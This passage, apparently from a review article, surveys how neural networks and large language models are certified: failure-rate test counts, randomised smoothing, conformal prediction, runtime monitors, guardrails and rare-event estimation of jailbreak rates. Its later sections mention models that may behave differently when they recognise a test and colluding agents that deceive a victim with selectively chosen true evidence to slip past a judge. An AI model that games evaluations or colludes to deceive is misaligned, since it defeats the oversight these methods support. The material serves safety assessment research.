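At 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so it takes about 30,000 tests without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁴. If one test fails, the requirement rises to about 47,000, and if the developer retrains the network to correct the failure, the count starts again. Bensalem and colleagues suggest Hoeffding's inequality as one option for such bounds, but it would require about 150 million tests without a failure to support the same claim, because it does not account for how little the results vary when failures are rare.

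Thirty thousand tests are feasible, and 10⁻⁴ is the highest probability of failure per demand that IEC 61508 allows at its strictest level. But a camera that takes 30 images a second gives a classifier 108,000 images an hour. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per image, the classifier would get about 11 wrong every hour. Either the rest of the vehicle has to tolerate isolated errors, or the classifier needs a much lower failure rate.

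For a rate of 10⁻⁹, the formula requires about 3 billion tests, or 95 years at one test per second. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini described the general problem in 1993, arguing that testing cannot demonstrate the ultra-high reliability expected of software in roles such as aircraft flight control. Confirming a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would take more than 100,000 years of operation. Their argument applied to all software, but the problem is more serious for neural networks because their developers cannot rely on traceable requirements instead.

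Simulators can run billions of tests, but the resulting guarantee applies to the simulator's images. Bensalem and colleagues caution that a "photo-realistic" image is not necessarily a "real" one. Rare-event estimation, which Huang's group now applies to AI agents, can reduce the number of tests needed by focusing them on likely failures.

### Guarantees attached to individual predictions

Huang's page gives randomised smoothing and conformal prediction as examples of statistical methods that scale to large models. It describes both as providing "per-input certificates", but they guarantee different things.

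Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing one. It adds random noise to an input many times, runs the original classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the most common answer has probability at least p, where p is above one half, then no change to the input smaller than R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the new classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of the bell curve lies. For pixel values between 0 and 1, with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. Since p has to be estimated from a sample of noisy copies, the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence. The method needs only the original classifier's outputs, so the number of neurons affects only the running time. The robustness certificate applies to the new classifier, not the original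 network, and does not show that the answer is right. It also covers only small changes. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of size 1.16 spread evenly would alter each value by less than one of its 256 levels.

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers. The developer sets aside some labelled examples, say 999, and scores each by how poorly the model's prediction fits the right label. To include the right label at least 90 per cent of the time, the developer takes the 900th lowest score as a cut-off. The set for a new input contains every label that scores no higher than the cut-off. The 90 per cent guarantee holds for any model, however poor, as long as the new input comes from the same distribution as the examples. A poor model produces larger sets. But the guarantee is an average over inputs. If one image in ten is taken at night, the sets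 could contain the right label for 95 per cent of daytime images and only 45 per cent of night-time ones, and the average would still be 90 per cent. It is therefore misleading to call conformal prediction a "per-input certificate", though the term fairly describes randomised smoothing.

Huang's group has applied randomised smoothing to systems that learn by trial and error, and has applied conformal prediction to image retrieval. A braking system could use the output of either method, but only if its designers decide what the car should do when the region certified by smoothing is too small or the conformal prediction set contains both "pedestrian" and "lamp post".

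### Certifying a model together with its monitor

Bensalem and colleagues propose to make that decision part of the system by certifying the model and a runtime monitor as a unit. Their monitor starts from a record of the network's past decisions. It groups similar inputs, or the features the network computed from them, and draws a box around each group. Positive boxes contain correct decisions and negative boxes contain wrong ones. The monitor accepts the network's decision on a new input if the input falls in a positive box and rejects the decision if the input falls in a negative box.

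The guarantee has two parts. The known samples inside each box support a bound of the same form as before, that the error rate there is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ. A separate bound covers how reliably the monitor detects whether a future input belongs in one of the boxes. Bensalem and colleagues do not give a formula that joins the two bounds, leaving it to future work.

Even without it, the boxes will probably need a great deal of data. If 30,000 clean samples fall evenly into 100 boxes, each box has 300, which is only enough to show that its error rate is below about one in 100. Samples used to determine a box's shape are also not independent tests of it, so the developer needs either new samples or a looser bound.

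A monitor can always increase safety by rejecting more. Bensalem and colleagues note that rejecting everything would make any network safe but useless. A guarantee for a network and its monitor therefore means little without a figure for how often the monitor intervenes, and the vehicle needs a safe fallback for when it does.

They acknowledge that a deterministic guarantee, meaning that failures never occur, is "infeasible in practice" because the environment is uncertain. They rank their statistical guarantee below a probabilistic one, which would state the probability that failures are absent, and write that practical methods for making such guarantees tight are missing.

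### The underwater vehicle

Huang's group has taken these ideas furthest in SOLITUDE, a project on safety arguments for autonomous underwater vehicles. The project began in October 2020 with funding from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and aimed to produce a safety case combining testing, verification, runtime monitoring and hazard analysis.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) presents the method, which connects proofs about single inputs with failure rates in use. It divides the possible inputs into small cells. For each cell, the assessor estimates the probability that an input in real use falls there and the proportion of the cell that the network gets wrong. The assessor then multiplies the two and adds up the results across all cells to estimate the probability of failure. If the network gets half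 of a cell wrong but only one input in a million falls there, that cell adds only 5 × 10⁻⁷ to the total, while a small weakness in a common cell can add much more. The method thus weights robustness evidence, the kind DLV and GeoRobust were built to provide, by how often it is relevant.

The main difficulty is the number of cells. Splitting each pixel's range in half produces about 10²³⁶ cells for a 784-pixel digit image. An assessor can examine only a sample, presumably around recorded data, and must estimate the operational profile for the rest. The Ministry of Defence also released the work for information only, not as policy, so SOLITUDE shows how to build such a safety case but is not an example of an authority accepting one.

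### Whether future inputs resemble the tested ones

All of these guarantees except randomised smoothing assume that the inputs a system receives in use follow the same distribution as the tests. The tests also have to be independent, which is easy to get wrong with camera images. At 30 images a second, 30,000 consecutive images cover about 17 minutes of driving, perhaps on one road in one kind of weather, so they provide far less evidence than 30,000 separate journeys would.

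A small change in the operational profile can also push the failure rate above the guaranteed bound. Suppose tests in clear weather support a bound of 10⁻⁴, but one future image in a hundred shows fog and the network gets a tenth of those wrong. Fog alone then causes failures at a rate of 10⁻³, ten times the bound. In general, if the profile changes for a share s of inputs, the worst-case failure rate rises from ε to ε + s. A guarantee of 10⁻⁴ therefore requires evidence that the profile is accurate to about the same degree, and collecting that evidence itself requires a large sample.

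Bensalem and colleagues would update the reliability estimate with data recorded in use. This can correct a mistaken profile, but only after the vehicle has encountered the situations the profile left out. Retraining the model on those situations also restarts the count of failure-free tests.

The monitor offers more immediate protection if it also treats any input outside all of its boxes as unsafe. Fog that makes images look unfamiliar would then trigger the fallback. This rule would not help when the network becomes less reliable on inputs that still fall inside a positive box, such as images of a new kind of vehicle that the network does not distinguish from an old one. The assumption is easier to defend for a shuttle on a fixed route, where engineers can record most of the conditions it will meet, than for a car that may be driven anywhere.

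## Verification of large language models and agents

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People use such models for almost anything, so the models have far more possible inputs than an image classifier, and there is far less agreement about the right answer. In their 2023 survey, which *Artificial Intelligence Review* accepted in 2024, Huang and colleagues reviewed more than 370 references and found "a conspicuous absence of research on verifying" these models. They expected white-box methods to work poorly on networks of this size and urged researchers to develop black-box methods instead.

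### Why the image methods do not carry over

Large language models are too large to verify by proof. Even the best verification tools struggle with vision transformers of 76,000 parameters. Language models are also transformers, and one with a billion parameters, small by today's standards, is about 13,000 times larger.

Researchers had verified some language networks before 2023, but these were much smaller and mostly sorted text into categories, such as favourable and unfavourable reviews. The proofs show that the category stays the same when someone replaces words with synonyms, which is the textual counterpart of pointwise robustness. If each word of a 20-word sentence has five possible replacements, the sentence has 6²⁰ versions, or nearly four quadrillion.

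Huang and colleagues also note that texts are hard to put in order. A rotation of 10 degrees lies between rotations of 5 and 15 degrees, and GeoRobust uses this order to infer how a network will behave at angles it has not tested. But no sentence lies between "take two tablets" and "take ten tablets", and changing one word can reverse a meaning. The lack of order is therefore an obstacle for the group's own black-box image methods as well as the white-box ones.

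The remaining obstacle is that a model can reply differently to the same prompt, because it usually picks each token at random from a probability distribution. Whether it is safe on a prompt x is then no longer a yes-or-no question. The earlier formula for the failure rate needs a probability in place of its bracket:

F = Σ p(x) × Op(x), summed over every possible prompt x

Here p(x) is the probability that the reply to x is a failure, and Op(x) is the operational profile, as before. A developer who tries every prompt once could easily miss a failure that occurs in one reply in a thousand, even if the prompt is common.

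### The framework for language models

Huang and colleagues kept the order of the earlier certification framework, in which resource-intensive verification comes only after falsification and explanation. Runtime monitors follow once the model is in use, and regulation applies throughout. Since nobody could yet verify a large model, the framework depended on its other parts.

Those parts had gaps too. Falsification relied on people to think up inputs that would make a model fail, and few people have that expertise. Huang and colleagues found no monitors for reasoning or coding errors in the output of large models. They thought a general monitor would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to build, but that specialised ones were more promising. Compilers and program verifiers can check generated code, and theorem provers can check mathematics, because engineers can often state precisely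 what a correct output is for those tasks. The framework included regulation because it may be impossible to build a language model that nobody can abuse.

The survey also suggested making the models smaller, for example by training a compact "student" model to imitate a large one, or by storing the parameters at lower precision. A proof about the student would not apply to the original, so the developer would have to deploy the student instead. Lower precision is less promising because it leaves the number of neurons unchanged.

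### Guardrails for particular uses

Developers had meanwhile begun to add guardrails to their models. These are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block or change anything harmful. In the 2023 survey, Huang and colleagues asked whether guardrails should themselves be verified. In the position paper *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024), Dong, Mu and colleagues, with Huang as corresponding author, argued that engineers should build guardrails by the same systematic process as safety-critical software, and cited ISO 26262 and DO-178 as models.

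Dong and colleagues examined three open-source guardrails. One of them, Meta's Llama Guard, is itself a language model that sorts messages into categories of harm defined by the user. Its reliability depends on how well it interprets those categories, so it can make the same kinds of mistake as the model it protects. Dong and colleagues found that guardrails seldom came with provable guarantees. They proposed scoring guardrails by certified bounds, either statistical or absolute, and combining learned components for common cases, where data is plentiful, with explicit rules for rare ones.

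A certified bound still needs a precise requirement, but Dong and colleagues note that fairness and toxicity are hard to define without a concrete context. A filter that blocks any mention of guns would be useless in a system for crime prevention. Requirements can also conflict. For example, a guardrail that refuses every sensitive question may be safe but is not very useful. Dong and colleagues conclude that guardrails should handle "specific, well-defined scenarios" and are not a universal solution. This is a considerable concession, because people use general-purpose chatbots for tasks their developers never listed.

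RobustifAI, an EU project that Huang coordinates, has 18 partners and a budget of €9.3 million, and runs from 2025 to 2028. According to Huang's University of Liverpool page, the partners aim to combine machine learning with logic and formal verification. The project is built around particular uses, and the partners will apply their results to self-driving cars, robots that help care for patients, and centres that monitor computer networks for attacks. The partners include the Hebrew University, where Guy Katz, the first author of *Reluplex*, works.

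### Estimating failures across a population of users

Narrower uses make failures easier to define, but they do not show how often failures happen. Even very low failure rates matter because so many people use these models. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per message would occur about 2,500 times a day. By the formula for failure-free tests, a developer would need about 3 million acceptable replies in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in a million.

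The Alignment Project, a research programme led by the UK AI Security Institute, funds Huang's group to find more efficient ways of estimating such probabilities. The work is intended for AI agents, models that take actions, such as running software, as well as producing text. One result is a method presented in *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), published in June. Huang is the corresponding author, one co-author works at the institute, and RobustifAI also contributed funding.

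SCARCE builds on subset simulation, which engineers have used for two decades to estimate how likely structures are to fail. The idea is to break a rare event into a series of more common ones. A probability of 10⁻⁵, for example, is the product of five probabilities of one in ten, each of which is easy to estimate. Wang and colleagues calculate that an estimate with 10 per cent error takes about 10 million samples by direct counting and 100,000 by subset simulation. SCARCE works as follows:

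1. A neural network converts each sample into a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. A scoring rule measures how close those numbers are to the numbers for known failures.
3. SCARCE sets a threshold that about a tenth of the samples pass, then generates new samples that also pass it.
4. It keeps raising the threshold in this way until it reaches the failures, and multiplies the proportions that passed at each stage.

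SCARCE derives its scoring rule from labelled examples, whereas older versions of subset simulation needed an expert to design it. Wang and colleagues first tried this on a classifier of handwritten digits. They measured the true failure rate using a million random alterations of each image, and it averaged 0.403 per cent. SCARCE's average estimates were between 0.402 and 0.403 per cent, while a standard version of subset simulation gave 0.96 per cent.

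For language models, the failure that Wang and colleagues study is a jailbreak, in which a user gets the model to break its safety policy. They assume that a fraction η of users are adversarial, meaning that they are trying to do this, and that everyone else's conversations contribute almost nothing:

P(violation) ≈ η × P(violation, given an adversarial user)

The experiment tested a small Meta model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,016 requests, about half of them harmful, with a 20-turn conversation for each. A reply counted as a violation if Llama Guard, acting as the judge, gave it more than an 80 per cent probability of being unsafe. The adversarial conversations produced violations at a rate of 5 to 25 per cent per turn. If one user in a thousand is adversarial, the rate across all users is between 5 and 25 in 100,000.

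The scoring rule only approximates the judge's verdict. SCARCE therefore estimates how many replies score above a cut-off and then applies a correction:

P(violation) = P(above cut-off) × precision / recall

Precision is the share of replies above the cut-off that are violations, and recall is the share of violations that are above the cut-off. If 20 replies in 100,000 are above the cut-off and precision is 60 per cent, about 12 of them are violations. With a recall of 80 per cent, those 12 are four-fifths of all violations, so the estimate is 15 violations in 100,000 replies.

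The best scoring rule gave estimates that differed from the reference rates by 2.6 per cent on average. The reference rates were uncertain by about 28 per cent in either direction, and Wang and colleagues claim only agreement within that margin. They had obtained the reference rates by counting violations in the adversarial conversations and multiplying by η. Counting works well for rates of 5 to 25 per cent, so the experiment shows that SCARCE can reproduce the results of a simpler method, but not yet that it can measure failures too rare to count.

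### The judge and the assumed users

This method uses a judge in place of a specification because nobody can list in advance every acceptable reply to an open-ended request. The 2023 survey proposed testing a model by checking whether its replies resembled a human's, and an automated judge makes such checks practical on a large scale.

But a judge's mistakes matter most when failures are rare. Suppose that one reply in 100,000 is a real violation and that the judge wrongly flags one safe reply in 10,000. The rate of flagged replies would be about 11 times the true rate of violations. If the judge instead missed half of the violations, the estimate would be half the true rate, however many samples the developer took. SCARCE's scores also come from the judge's internal activations, so close agreement between the scores and the judge's verdicts is not evidence that the verdicts are right.

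The value of η is an assumption about people, and doubling it doubles the estimate. Accidental violations in replies to ordinary users may also matter. If one user in a thousand is adversarial, ordinary users outnumber adversarial ones by 999 to one, so accidental violations in 5 of every 100,000 replies to ordinary users would double the lowest estimate above.

Adversarial users can also change their methods. When Wang and colleagues switched to a different type of attack and kept the old correction, the error was about 42 per cent. Refitting the correction to labelled examples of the new attack reduced the error to 2.93 per cent, but in real use those examples would be available only after the attacks began. The estimate also assumes that the model behaves in use as it does in tests, which may be false if the model can recognise a test.

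The experiments involved conversations, not agents, and Wang and colleagues place open-ended deployment outside the scope of their work. Agents could be much harder to judge. Huang's University of Liverpool page describes another paper from the group, in which colluding agents mislead a victim using only truthful evidence. A judge that checked each message for accuracy would miss the deception, because the agents mislead through their choice of which evidence to present.

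### Estimates and proven bounds

Even with a perfect judge and a correct value of η, an estimate needs a known margin of error. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, argue that estimates without a proof of their accuracy "fall short in offering rigorous safety certification". Their criticism is aimed at earlier methods from other groups, and they do not cite SCARCE. Wang and colleagues do prove something about SCARCE's accuracy, on the assumption that no stage overestimates its proportion on average. With confidence 1 − δ:

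estimate ≤ true probability / δ

At 95 per cent confidence, the inequality caps the estimate at 20 times the true probability. It sets no lower limit, so a method that always returned zero would satisfy it. In certification, underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead an authority to accept an unsafe system.

Nazeri and colleagues compute a lower bound on p(x), the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. The possible replies form a tree that branches at every token, and the model gives a probability for each branch. Their program uses the model's internal activations to choose the branches that seem most likely to lead to harm, then adds up the probabilities of the harmful replies it finds. Unexplored branches could only increase this sum, so it never exceeds the true probability, even if the activations are a poor guide.

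This is a lower bound on the probability of failure, so it can show that a model is too dangerous for a given use but not that it is safe enough. For an upper bound, Nazeri and colleagues use ordinary sampling. In one test of a small Llama model, the two methods together placed the probability of harm between about 4 in 10 million and 5 per cent. A much larger sample could lower the upper bound. The bounds are rigorous, but three of the four experiments used a crude specification of harm, which counted a reply as harmful if it contained a term from a short list.

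Other new methods also do not establish the upper bound. Liu and colleagues prove that their estimates for a fixed prompt are correct on average, but this does not limit the error of any single estimate. They too expect a learned evaluator to identify failures in practice. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, describe the field as "still in its infancy" and demonstrate their approach on an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories.

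This work modifies Huang and colleagues' 2023 forecast. Exhaustive proof still does not scale to large language models, but white-box information has become useful for deciding where to sample.

A certificate for a deployed model would need an upper bound on F, which covers both the variety of prompts and the randomness of the replies. A developer could get this bound by drawing independent prompts from real use and judging one reply to each, as with an image classifier. The bound would hold only while people kept using the model in the same way.

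### The wider debate over formal guarantees

Some researchers want stronger guarantees than these. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and co-authors proposed that an AI system come with a proof that it meets a safety specification. The proof would rely on a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Dalrymple pursued the idea at ARIA, a British research funding agency. The reading list in ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* includes work on branch-and-bound verification of neural networks, the approach the leading competition tools use.

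Andrew Dickson criticised the proposal the same year in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dickson compares world models with the models structural engineers use to estimate forces and tolerances in a bridge, and observes that Dalrymple and co-authors hope to go far beyond such estimates, to very strong proofs. But a proof about a model of a bridge applies to the real bridge only as far as the model is accurate. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* makes a similar point about software: proving that code meets its specification does not show that the specification matches the world.

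In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a supporter of provable safety argued that engineers need to design systems whose safety can be formally verified, but conceded that the transition from current technology might involve "great hardship and loss of life". Huang's group has tried this approach on a small scale by training neural networks with a structure that makes them easier to verify, but this does not help certify existing language models.

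Huang's papers answer part of Dickson's objection. Bensalem and colleagues had already given up on proving that failures never occur, and a statistical bound does not need a world model if the tests come from real use. The position paper on guardrails also does not promise safety in every context. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) adds the defence that a proof's assumptions and boundaries make it meaningful, as long as other people can inspect them. A statistical guarantee can meet that condition if it specifies its judge, assumed users and confidence level.

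The papers do not solve how to connect the specification to the world, because someone still has to decide what counts as a failure and predict how people will use the system. Engineers can do both reasonably well for a hospital robot with a fixed set of tasks. Huang's group has no method for doing either for a general-purpose assistant, and more accurate estimation cannot make up for that.

Experts on AI safety see promise in research that does not depend on complete proofs. In *Expert Survey*, 53 of them assessed 105 areas of safety and security research, and the directions they rated most promising centred on early warning and monitoring, including the oversight of agents.

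Some advocates of formal methods have turned to computer security, where precise specifications are easier to write. *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025), an issue of a newsletter that first covered guaranteed safe AI, announced a more direct focus on AI security. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a report on whether formal methods could secure the infrastructure AI runs on. Proofs about that infrastructure could help keep intruders away from a model, but they would not limit what the model tells its users or does as an agent.
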